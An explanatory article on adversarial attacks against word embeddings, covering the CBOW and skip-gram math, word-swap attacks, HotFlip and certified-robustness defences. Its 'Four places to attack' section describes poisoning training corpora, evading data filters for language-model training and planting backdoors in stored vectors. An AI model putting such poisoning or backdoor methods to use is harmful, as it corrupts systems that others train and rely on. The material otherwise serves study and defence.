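# Adversarial Perturbation of Word Embeddings and Their Context Inputs

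## How word embeddings learn from context, and where they can be attacked

A word embedding is a vector, usually a list of a few hundred numbers, that represents a word in a computer program. The program learns the vectors from a large body of text (a corpus), so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. This lets the program compute with meaning, at least roughly. Spelling doesn't help with this, because nothing in the letters of "cat" and "feline" connects the two words. Adversarial perturbation of word embeddings means deliberately changing something the vectors or their use depend on, usually by a small amount, so that the program gives an output the attacker wants. An attacker might swap a few words in a message, misspell one of them, plant text where developers will collect it to train the next embedding, or tamper with a file of finished vectors.

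Word embeddings rely on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from the 1950s that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) quotes the linguist J. R. Firth's version: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". If a word's vector is learned from the words around it, anyone who controls those words has some control over the vector.

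### From words to vectors

Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ words, numbered 1 to $V$. The simplest way to feed word number $k$ to a neural network is as a one-hot vector, which has $V$ entries, all 0 except for a 1 in position $k$. Any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so they carry no information about meaning. The network first multiplies the one-hot vector by a matrix with $V$ rows and $N$ columns, where $N$ is the length of the embedding. As Rong (2014) points out in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, this multiplication just copies row $k$, so the matrix is in effect a lookup table with one row per word.

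The usual measure of closeness between two rows is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The dot product $a\cdot b$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Stanford's download page for the GloVe vectors lists the nearest neighbours of "frog" as "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus". Four of these are Latin names for groups of frogs, and the program found them from word use alone.

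The standard definition of a word's "company" is its context window, the few words on either side, which a program can count.

### CBOW and skip-gram

Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, learns its vectors by predicting words within a context window. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) proposed two versions in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Continuous bag of words (CBOW) predicts the missing central word from the words around it, while skip-gram predicts each surrounding word from the central one.

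Take the sentence "the nurse gave the patient some water", with a window of two words on each side. When "patient" is the central word, its context $C$ is "gave", "the", "some" and "water". Every word has two vectors, because it can play two parts. Its input vector $u$ is the row the model looks up when it reads the word, and its output vector $v$ is the one against which the model scores the word as a candidate answer. CBOW averages the input vectors of the context and takes the dot product with the candidate's output vector, which Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, write as

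$$s(w,C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}u_c\cdot v_w$$

So the score for "patient" is $\tfrac14(u_{\text{gave}}+u_{\text{the}}+u_{\text{some}}+u_{\text{water}})\cdot v_{\text{patient}}$. The average keeps no record of word order (hence "bag"), and each of the four words has an equal share in it. A function called the softmax then turns the scores of all candidates into probabilities:

$$p(w\mid C)=\frac{e^{s(w,C)}}{\sum_{w'}e^{s(w',C)}}$$

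If the vocabulary contained only "patient", "doctor" and "bicycle", with made-up scores of 3, 2 and −1, their probabilities would be 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

Skip-gram reads "patient" and makes four separate guesses, scoring "gave" as $u_{\text{patient}}\cdot v_{\text{gave}}$ and so on. Training pushes up the log probability of the neighbours that really occurred, averaged over the corpus, an objective set out by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. For a corpus of $T$ words, with $C_t$ standing for the words in the window around the word $w_t$ at position $t$, the quantity to maximise is

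$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{c\in C_t}\log p(c\mid w_t)$$

Training corrects the vectors a little after each window. For CBOW, write $h$ for the averaged input, $y_w$ for the probability the model gave to word $w$, and $t_w$ for the truth (1 for the word that stood there, 0 for all others). Rong derives the correction to the output vectors as

$$v_w \leftarrow v_w-\eta\,(y_w-t_w)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The right answer's output vector moves towards $h$, and the output vectors of words that got too much probability move away from it. The input vectors of the context words get a matching correction, each at $1/|C|$ of full strength. Rong compares the result to words tied together with strings, which pull them back and forth until their positions settle. Two words with the same neighbours feel the same pulls, so they end up close together even if they never share a sentence.

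Training with the full softmax is too slow, because computing its denominator and updating the vectors both require a pass over the whole vocabulary for every window in the corpus. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues put typical vocabularies at between $10^5$ and $10^7$ words, and their own had 692,000. Three methods are commonly used to avoid this problem. Hierarchical softmax places the words at the leaves of a binary tree and learns the left-or-right choices that lead to each one, so about 20 choices replace 692,000 scores. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) trains the model to tell the word that occurred from words drawn at random, in a way that still recovers the probabilities of the full model. Negative sampling is a simpler version of NCE that still learns useful vectors but no longer recovers correct probabilities.

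### GloVe: fitting the counts directly

Word2vec passes over the corpus window by window, and never adds up how often two words met. GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, introduced a year later, starts from that total. Let $X_{ij}$ be the number of times word $j$ occurs in the context of word $i$. GloVe looks for word vectors $w_i$, context vectors $\tilde w_j$ and single-number offsets $b_i$, $\tilde b_j$ that minimise

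$$J=\sum_{i,j=1}^{V}f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

The dot product of two words' vectors, plus offsets, should match the logarithm of how often the words occurred together. The weight $f(x)$ is $(x/100)^{3/4}$ for counts $x$ below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more, so rare pairs matter less and very common pairs don't dominate. Pairs that never occurred together, which make up 75–95% of the table, have weight zero and don't affect training.

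The model uses logarithms because they turn ratios into differences, and Pennington and colleagues argue that the ratios carry the meaning. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. The ratio was close to 1 for "water" (1.36), which is related to both words, and for "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither.

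### Where people still use these vectors

Word2vec and GloVe are static embeddings, meaning that each word has the same vector wherever it appears. *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (2026) repeats the common criticism that "bank" has one vector for both the side of a river and the place that holds money. Models such as BERT compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, and they and their successors are now used for most language tasks. People still use static vectors when they want speed or want to see what they are measuring.

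Social scientists still use static word embeddings. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, describes studies that use directions in the vector space to measure how a society's texts treat class, gender or ethnicity. He argues that static vectors remain attractive for this because a researcher can check what a direction means by listing the words nearest to it. Historical linguists use them too. *DHPLT* (2026), a multilingual collection for tracking changes in word meaning, includes new skip-gram models, trained with negative sampling, for every language and period it covers. Static models are also fast on ordinary processors. Hugging Face's *Train 400x faster Static Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* (2025) reports models that run 100 to 400 times faster there than leading sentence encoders, and suggests running them on devices and in web browsers. *Static Word Embeddings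 for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) also targets smartphones.

The highest-stakes use of word embeddings is probably filtering training data for language models, because anyone who can fool the filter has some influence over what a model trains on. The usual tool is fastText, Facebook's successor to word2vec. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a fastText classifier that selects English documents kept 28.2% of a raw web collection. For the Turkish model in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), fastText filtered about 8,880 documents a second, while the BERT classifier it imitated filtered 96.5, and the two agreed 94.4% of the time. A fastText classifier learns its vectors from labelled documents rather than from neighbouring words, but it looks them up and averages them much as CBOW does.

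### Worst-case changes and random ones

The modern study of such fooling began with images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes a classifier $f$ give a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l$$

They called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times stronger, made the digits hardly readable to people, but 51% were still classified correctly. An adversarial perturbation is therefore a small change chosen to do the most damage, and a model's tolerance of random noise is poor evidence that it can withstand an attack.

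Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of neural networks. CBOW is a simple case of this, because its score is linear in the averaged context $h$. To make "doctor" score higher than "patient", an attacker has to raise $h\cdot d$, where $d = v_{\text{doctor}}-v_{\text{patient}}$ is the difference of their output vectors. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ along $d$ raises this dot product by $\varepsilon\|d\|$, while one of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by only about $\varepsilon\|d\|/\sqrt{N}$. For vectors of 300 numbers, the first change is about 17 times larger. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, gives the same square-root scaling for linear classifiers in general.

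An attacker can set a pixel to any value in its range, but someone who edits a sentence can only replace words, which swaps one row of the lookup table for another, and there may be no row that points in quite the right direction. Only an attacker who can change the vectors directly gets the full factor of 17.

### Four places to attack

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it, but may be able to send queries and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge. Many attacks on embeddings are gray-box because popular word vectors are public downloads, so the attacker may have the exact lookup table without knowing which classifier uses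 it.

The context at prediction time is the easiest place to attack, because anyone whose text the program reads can do it, such as the sender of an email or the writer of a product review. The attacker has to be able to change a few words, generally without a human reader noticing anything odd. An attacker who has the input and output vectors can calculate how each word swap changes the score before sending anything. Without them, the attacker has to use trial and error, which takes many queries.

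Misspellings can disrupt the lookup itself, because a misspelled word may have no row in the embedding table. Many programs drop words that have no row. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026), which follows texts word by word through GloVe's vector space, lost under 2% of the words in its four sample texts this way, mostly names, archaic forms and dialect. Dropping words is harmless when the losses are accidental, but less so when an attacker chooses them. The attacker needs to know little beyond whether the system stores only whole words. FastText can also add vectors for runs of three to six letters, so "pateint" keeps at least the "pat" of "patient".

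To attack the training corpus, a person has to get text into it before training starts, and some corpora include text from sites where anyone can post. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained one set of new GloVe vectors on about 220 billion tokens, including 68.9 billion from Reddit, which is open to public posting, and 87.2 billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The attacker cannot inspect the vectors before they exist, but can train substitutes on similar public text. The attacker does need to know which sources the developers will collect, and roughly when. For their other set of vectors, Carlson and colleagues used a Wikipedia dump dated 20 July 2024, so an edit that volunteers had reverted before the dump would have had no effect. The attacker also has to add enough text, because a new word had to occur 20 times in that corpus to get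 a vector, and under the weighting in the original GloVe paper, a pair of words with a count of 1 has a weight of only 0.03.

Finally, an attacker can alter the stored vectors, either by gaining write access to the victim's file or by getting the victim to download an altered copy. The attacker can then see the whole table and move any word's vector anywhere. A partial safeguard is a checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The code behind *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* verifies one each time it loads the GloVe vectors. A match shows that the file is the one Stanford published, but it can't reveal malicious text that was already in the training data. An attacker who can also control the input can plant a backdoor, a hidden change to the vectors that has no noticeable effect in ordinary use, and later activate it by sending text that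 contains the trigger word.

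## What changing the context words does to a prediction

CBOW is so simple that anyone who has its two tables of vectors can calculate exactly how swapping a context word will change the output. For most neural networks, an attacker can only estimate the change unless they try the swap.

### The effect of one swap

With a window of $m$ words on each side, CBOW reads $2m$ context words and averages their input vectors into $h$. Let $a$ be the word it currently predicts and $b$ a rival. The margin of $a$ over $b$ is the difference between their scores:

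$$M=h\cdot(v_a-v_b)=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{2m}u_i\cdot(v_a-v_b)$$

As long as $M$ is positive, $a$ ranks above $b$. The softmax preserves this order.

Suppose the attacker replaces one context word, with input vector $u$, by another with input vector $u'$. The average moves by $(u'-u)/2m$ and everything else stays as it was, so the margin changes by

$$\Delta M=\frac{(v_a-v_b)\cdot(u'-u)}{2m}$$

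This is exact, even if the two words have nothing in common, because the margin is linear in $h$.

This example uses made-up vectors of two numbers each. The gap in "poured hot ___ into cup" could hold "coffee", with output vector (2, 0), or "cement", with output vector (0, 2). Their difference is (2, −2), so the first number in a context word's vector counts towards coffee and the second towards cement. The input vectors are (1, 1) for "poured", (2, 0) for "hot", (0, 0) for "into" and (3, 0) for "cup". Their average is (1.5, 0.25), which gives a margin of 2.5 in favour of coffee. "Cup" contributes 1.5, "hot" contributes 1, and the other two words contribute nothing.

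If the attacker replaces "cup" with "mixer", whose vector is (0, 3), the margin changes by (2, −2)·(−3, 3)/4 = −3. It falls to −0.5, and the prediction becomes "cement". Replacing "cup" with "mug", whose vector is (2.6, 0.2), lowers the margin by only 0.3, to 2.2. If "coffee" and "cement" were the only candidates, the probability of "coffee" would fall from 92% to 38% with "mixer" and to 90% with "mug".

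Because CBOW divides by $2m$, a wider window helps against an attacker who can change only one word. But with ten context words, each word that supports the right answer also has only a tenth of the weight, and the attacker has ten words to choose from. *Context encoders as a simple but powerful extension of word2vec* (Horn, 2017) describes a version of CBOW that sums the context vectors instead of averaging them. Summing multiplies the margin and every change to it by $2m$, so the same swaps flip the prediction.

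### Checking every combination of swaps

The sum in the margin has one term for each position, and each term depends only on the word in that position. The worst combination of swaps is therefore just the worst swap at each position. If $S_i$ is the set of input vectors allowed at position $i$, including the original word's, the lowest margin the attacker can reach is

$$M_{\min}=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{2m}\min_{u'\in S_i}\,(v_a-v_b)\cdot u'$$

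An attacker who may change only $k$ words picks the $k$ positions where the best swap lowers the margin most.

Suppose the attacker may replace "poured" with "tipped" (0.8, 1.2), "hot" with "warm" (1.6, 0.4) and "cup" with "mug". These swaps lower the margin by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Together they reduce it to 1.6, so three subtractions are enough to prove that "coffee" scores higher than "cement" in all eight possible sentences. This method saves more computation as the number of words grows. With eight substitutes for each of ten context words, there are about 3.5 billion versions of the context but only 90 dot products to calculate. To make sure that no other word overtakes "coffee", one repeats the check for each rival in the vocabulary.

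This shortcut does not work for other models. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof uses a score that depends on how close the sum of the word vectors comes to a target, which makes choosing the swaps equivalent to choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact total, a well-known hard problem. The paper also shows that the problem becomes easy if the classifier is replaced by its first-order approximation, because the score is then a sum of one term per position. CBOW's margin equals its first-order approximation, so solving this easier problem gives the exact best swaps for CBOW.

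The shortcut works only if swapping one word doesn't change which substitutes are allowed for the others. An earlier attack didn't meet this condition because it used a language model to filter out odd-sounding sentences, so changing one word could allow or forbid changes to others. When Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) adapted that attack in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, they solved this problem by defining the allowed substitutes for every word relative to the original sentence.

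### When a swap is adversarial

CBOW is right to change its prediction for "mixer" and keep it for "mug", because something poured into a mixer is more likely to be cement than coffee. A swap is adversarial only if it changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. $\Delta M$ measures the size of the change, but someone still has to judge whether the answer should have changed.

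In word prediction, it is hard to judge whether the correct answer has stayed the same after an attack, because the correct word depends on the context that the attacker is editing. Most experiments therefore use classifiers. A film review that was negative before the attack should still be negative afterwards, which people can check. According to *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), synonym attacks aim to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid arousing suspicion.

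Word vectors are a poor guide to which swaps preserve meaning. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts, so a distributional model puts them close together. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) points out that a sentiment classifier should change its label when "bad" replaces "good". Many researchers use counter-fitted vectors, which start from ordinary vectors and push antonyms apart, but chains of neighbours can still connect antonyms. Jia and colleagues considered giving one shared vector to all words linked by such a chain, which would make swaps between them harmless. Of their 50,000 words, 19,122 would have ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

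Published success rates include some swaps that a careful reader would reject. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov et al., 2018) also used counter-fitted vectors. One of its examples changes the "second worst" Thai food a reviewer had ever eaten to the "second largest", and the classifier's confidence that the review is negative falls from 99% to 0%. On average, though, the altered texts kept their meaning fairly well. People labelled 93% of the original Yelp reviews correctly and 87% of the altered ones.

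### Perturbed vectors and real words

An attacker who could change the vectors directly would have to move the average $h$ by at least $M/\|v_a-v_b\|$ to bring the margin to zero. In the coffee example, this distance is 2.5/2.83, or 0.88, in the direction (−1, 1). Moving all four context vectors by 0.88 in that direction would be enough, as would moving "cup" alone four times as far.

To turn either of these perturbed contexts into text, the attacker has to replace each perturbed vector with that of a real word, usually the nearest. If the attacker spreads the perturbation over all four words, "cup" moves to about (2.4, 0.6) and is replaced by "mug", the nearest of the example's words. "Hot" becomes "warm", "poured" becomes "tipped" and "into" stays the same. These replacements raise the margin from zero back to 1.6, so the attack fails. If the attacker moves only "cup", it moves to (0.5,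 2.5), where the nearest word is "mixer". Replacing "cup" with "mixer" flips the prediction but also changes the meaning of the sentence.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, tested this procedure on convolutional networks, which combine the vectors of neighbouring words through learned filters. They used GloVe vectors for about 2.2 million words. They calculated the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the vectors raises the loss fastest. In one version, they moved every number in every word vector up or down by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, according to the sign of the gradient, and searched for the nearest real words. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy at each stage.

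| Texts | Unaltered | Perturbed vectors | Real words, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | Real words, $\varepsilon=0.40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 87.9% | 12.1% | 67.7% | 13.3% |
| Reuters news, 2 topics | 98.5% | 1.5% | 96.8% | 65.0% |
| Reuters news, 5 topics | 87.0% | 11.3% | 84.6% | 58.8% |

The perturbed vectors did the same damage at both step sizes. With the smaller step, mapping the vectors back to real words undid most of this damage, presumably because most vectors were still closest to their original words. More of the damage remained with the larger step, but large steps can end at words unrelated to the original. In one example from a different gradient method, changing "cliché" to "TahitiNut" was enough to flip the label of a film review.

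Accuracy on perturbed vectors is therefore a poor guide to what someone who can only type words could do. It is more relevant to developers who perturb vectors during training to make a model more robust.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, avoids the rounding problem by considering only real substitutes from the start. Let $J$ be the model's loss on the correct answer and $\nabla_{u_i}J$ its gradient with respect to the vector at position $i$. The method estimates the effect of a swap as

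$$\Delta J\approx\nabla_{u_i}J\cdot(u'-u_i)$$

One run of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every substitute at every position. Trying the swaps directly would take a separate run for each.

The estimate is exact for CBOW's margin, because the gradient at every position is $(v_a-v_b)/2m$ and the formula becomes the one for $\Delta M$. It is only approximate for the loss, which is curved. In the coffee example with two candidates, replacing "cup" with "mug" raises the loss by 0.026, and the estimate is 0.023. Replacing "cup" with "mixer" raises the loss by 0.90, but the estimate is only 0.23. The estimate still ranks the two swaps correctly, which is all the attacker needs here. In a network with several layers, the ranking can also be wrong.

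HotFlip fooled a classifier that reads text letter by letter on more than 90% of news items, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. It did much worse on whole words. They required the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the classifier's answer on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had got right. In one negative review, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a remark about the film's title made the classifier call the whole review positive. A model that averages word vectors could easily make the same mistake, because a more positive word shifts the average in the same direction whatever it describes.

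The strict rules explain part of that low figure, but the gradient is also less reliable for words. Lei and colleagues compared three ways of choosing swaps against a convolutional network. Each method had the same substitutes available and could change at most 20% of the words. On Yelp reviews, the gradient method of Gong and colleagues succeeded 9.1% of the time. A greedy search, which tries each possible swap on the model and keeps the best one before looking for the next, succeeded 45.0% of the time. Lei and colleagues' own method reached 55.9% in about a quarter of the greedy search's time. It uses the gradient only to choose five promising positions, then tries all combinations of substitutes there. They attribute the gradient method's low success rate to sharp bends in the network's response and to synonyms whose vectors aren't very close together.

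They also proved that for some simplified networks, greedy search gets at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Those networks have diminishing returns, meaning that a swap helps the attacker less when other swaps have already been made. In CBOW, each swap changes the margin by an amount that doesn't depend on the other swaps, so gradient and greedy search would both find the best set. We can therefore infer little about CBOW from how the methods rank on other networks.

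### Why synonyms get different vectors

If "cup" and "mug" had the same input vector, swapping them would not change the prediction. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* traces part of the weakness of text classifiers to differences between the vectors of such similar words in the embedding layer, the lookup table at the start of the network. The rest comes from the layers above, which an attacker can push into unusual regions, much as with an image classifier.

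The best evidence for the first part is that the attack worked on Naive Bayes, a classifier with no hidden layers that gives each word a fixed weight for each class and adds the weights up. In the 2018 paper, a greedy search over synonyms reduced its accuracy on Yelp reviews from 87.9% to 9.0%, while random synonyms reduced it only to 86.8%. The accuracy of an LSTM, a network that reads words in order and keeps a running memory, fell from 95.3% to 24.0%. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) later reported different accuracies under attack, 44.5% for Naive Bayes and 33.2% for the LSTM. Linear models are vulnerable in both versions, but the results conflict on whether they are more vulnerable than deep ones.

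The 2021 paper explains the differences between synonyms mainly by chance. "Definitely" and "certainly" mean nearly the same, but in a limited set of reviews one of them will happen to occur more often in the positive ones. The classifier learns this accident as if it were information, and the attacker can use it. Suppose $V$ words have no real connection with the label, each makes up at most a fraction $p$ of the text, and the training set has $D$ words. Call a word spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies in the two classes exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. The expected number of spurious words is then at least

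$$V\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1D\left(\frac1p-1\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Take a million words of training text and 10,000 neutral words that each occur about ten times. By this formula, about 570 of them will look at least 1.65 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, purely by luck. More training text reduces the number, while a larger vocabulary of rare words increases it.

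However, some differences between synonyms are real. "Awfully" can appear in "awfully bad" and in "awfully great deal", so its frequencies give the classifier information that those of "very" may not.

CBOW has no hidden layers, so all of its weakness to synonyms is in the vectors. The proof by Kuleshov and colleagues concerns class labels, but something similar probably happens when a model learns from neighbouring words. If "mug" is rare in the corpus, its vector depends on a few context windows and the other words that happened to be in them.

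### Skip-gram reads only one word

Skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the central word, so at prediction time there is no context to average. Changing the neighbours has no effect on the probabilities it gives, although it does change which of those probabilities a program looks up if it scores how well the words of a text fit together. The attacker has to change the one word that skip-gram reads. The margin between two possible neighbours $a$ and $b$ then changes by

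$$\Delta M=(v_a-v_b)\cdot(u'-u)$$

This has no factor of $1/2m$, so each swap counts in full. With the vectors of the coffee example, skip-gram reading "cup" would prefer "coffee" to "cement" as a neighbour by a margin of 6. "Mug" would reduce this to 4.8 and "mixer" to −6. "Mug" therefore uses up 20% of the margin, compared with 12% in CBOW, where "hot" also supports "coffee" and the attacker has left it alone. On the other hand, the attacker has only one position to work with and can't combine several harmless-looking swaps. The defender has just one list of synonyms to check. (Real CBOW and skip-gram vectors would differ, since the two models train them differently.)

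Neighbouring words shape skip-gram's vectors only during training, so an attacker who wants to change the vectors through context has more to gain from altering the training text than later inputs.

### Certified robustness to word substitution

The exact check for CBOW also works for any classifier that averages word vectors and then applies one linear layer. This includes FastText if its optional features for word sequences are switched off. The check does not work for models with hidden layers, because a swap in one position can change the effect of a swap in another. Testing every combination of swaps is infeasible, since a typical IMDB review has $10^{31}$ variants with the substitutes that Jia and colleagues allowed.

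Interval bound propagation can prove that no combination of allowed word swaps will change a prediction. For each position in the text, the method finds the lowest and highest value that each number in the word vector takes across all the allowed words. It uses these bounds to calculate the lowest and highest values that each unit in the next layer could take, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case, the prediction is certified for that text.

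Certificates of this kind are safe, but they can overstate the attacker's effect. In the coffee example, suppose the attacker may replace "cup" with "mug" or with "glass", whose vector is (2.9, 0.5). Each swap lowers the margin by 0.3. The box around the three words also contains the point (2.6, 0.5), which isn't a word and lowers the margin by 0.45. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses a tighter shape for attackers with a limited number of swaps. It multiplies the effect of each single swap by the number of swaps allowed. For "tipped", "warm" and "mug", this gives three times the largest single drop, or 1.2, while the true worst case is 0.9.

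Jia and colleagues made their models easier to certify by including the worst-case bound in the training loss. One model, a close relative of CBOW, averages the word vectors of a review and passes the result through a small two-layer network. The table compares three ways of training it. The attack figure comes from a search that may miss some successful swaps, so the true accuracy lies between the two columns.

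| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| With randomly swapped synonyms added | 34.6% | 3.5% |
| Against the worst-case bound | 70.5% | 68.9% |

Averaging alone gave this model almost no protection, and training it on random synonyms helped much less than training it against the worst case. A convolutional network did slightly better, with 74.2% certified, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

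Deeper models need other methods. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that interval bounds give no usable certificate for BERT, because they widen exponentially with depth. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the model as a black box. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models by making many copies of the text, masking or replacing random words in each, and taking the most common label. A few words chosen by an attacker affect only some of the copies, so a large enough majority can't change. The drawback is that the model has to classify many copies of each text.

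Recent work has also tried to limit how strongly a network reacts to its input. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate an upper bound on each first derivative of the output and train the network to make these bounds small. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add bounds on the second derivatives. If $\delta_j$ is the change in the $j$-th input number, and $A_j$ and $B_{jk}$ are the two kinds of bound, an output $F$ can change by at most

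$$|\Delta F|\le\sum_j A_j|\delta_j|+\frac12\sum_{j,k}B_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

The second sum is zero for CBOW's margin, so the newer method would add nothing. Bouri and colleagues note that their method is ineffective where a model is linear.

The tests by Bouri and colleagues are among the newest on models that take GloVe vectors as input. On IMDB reviews, an ordinary bidirectional LSTM kept only 0.2% of its correct answers under an attack with dictionary synonyms. Training with first-derivative bounds raised this to 76.8%, and adding second-derivative bounds raised it to 86.1%, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, a convolutional network kept 88.6% of its correct answers under attack, but it had answered only 63.3% correctly to begin with, so its accuracy under attack was about 56%. Bouri and colleagues call such results certified accuracy,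 but the figures come from running particular attacks, and a better search might lower them. Neither paper tests CBOW or any other model that simply averages its context. The closest measurements appear to be the 2019 results of Jia and colleagues.

Bouri and Saoud also object that most certificates assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. The exact check for CBOW has the same limit. It can show that "mug" is harmless, but the proof doesn't cover "beaker" unless that word was on the list of substitutes it checked. Adding words to the list takes only a few more dot products. But if the list included "mixer", the prediction would fail the check, and the model could pass only by ignoring a word that distinguishes coffee from cement.

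## How noise-contrastive training affects vulnerability

The formulas for context swaps hold for any CBOW or skip-gram vectors, but training determines how large the margins are initially and how much text an attacker has to plant to move a word. Both depend on how the program uses random "noise" words to avoid computing the full softmax. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) corrects for how often the program draws each noise word, while negative sampling omits this correction.

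### Telling observed words from noise

Let $c$ be the model's input, which is the whole window in CBOW and the central word in skip-gram, and let $w$ be a word the model scores. Each training step uses the word that occurred with $c$ and $k$ noise words drawn from a noise distribution $q$. The model classifies each of these words as observed or noise.

Dyer (2014), in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling*, works out the correct odds. The word $w$ is the observed word with probability $p(w\mid c)$, and it appears among the noise words $k\,q(w)$ times on average, so

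$$\frac{P(\text{observed})}{P(\text{noise})}=\frac{p(w\mid c)}{k\,q(w)}$$

Suppose "coffee" fills the gap in some context 2% of the time and makes up 0.01% of the noise. With five noise words for each observed word, the odds that a "coffee" in this context was observed rather than drawn from the noise are 0.02 to 5 × 0.0001, or 40 to 1.

NCE builds the same odds into the classifier, with $e^{s(w,c)}$ in place of the unknown $p(w\mid c)$:

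$$\log\frac{P(\text{observed})}{P(\text{noise})}=s(w,c)-\log\big(k\,q(w)\big)$$

The classifier does best when $s(w,c)=\log p(w\mid c)$, because its odds then match the true odds. For "coffee", this score is log 0.02, or about −3.9. The scores are then the log probabilities of a full language model, although the program never summed over the vocabulary.

This only works if the values of $e^{s(w,c)}$ add up to the same number, such as 1, for every context. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove that NCE recovers the right probabilities under this condition and can fail without it. They also analyse a ranking version, in which the model picks the observed word from a set that also contains the $k$ noise words. This version doesn't need the condition, because a context's total affects every word in the set equally and cancels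 out.

### Leaving out the correction

Negative sampling uses the score itself as the log-odds. The true odds haven't changed, so the best score is now

$$s(w,c)=\log p(w\mid c)-\log\big(k\,q(w)\big)$$

For "coffee" this is log 40, or 3.7. If the program draws noise words as often as they occur in the corpus, $q(w)=p(w)$ and the formula becomes

$$s(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w\mid c)}{p(w)}-\log k=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

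Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. "Coffee" is 200 times as likely in this context as elsewhere, so its PMI is 5.3. Subtracting log 5 gives 3.7 again.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), derived this result for skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) by counting pairs. Let $\#(w,c)$ be the number of times $w$ and $c$ occur together, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ the number of pairs that contain each of them, and $|D|$ the number of pairs in the corpus. The pair $(w,c)$ comes up $\#(w,c)$ times as an observed pair and about $k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$ times as noise. The best score is the logarithm of the ratio between these two numbers:

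$$s(w,c)=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

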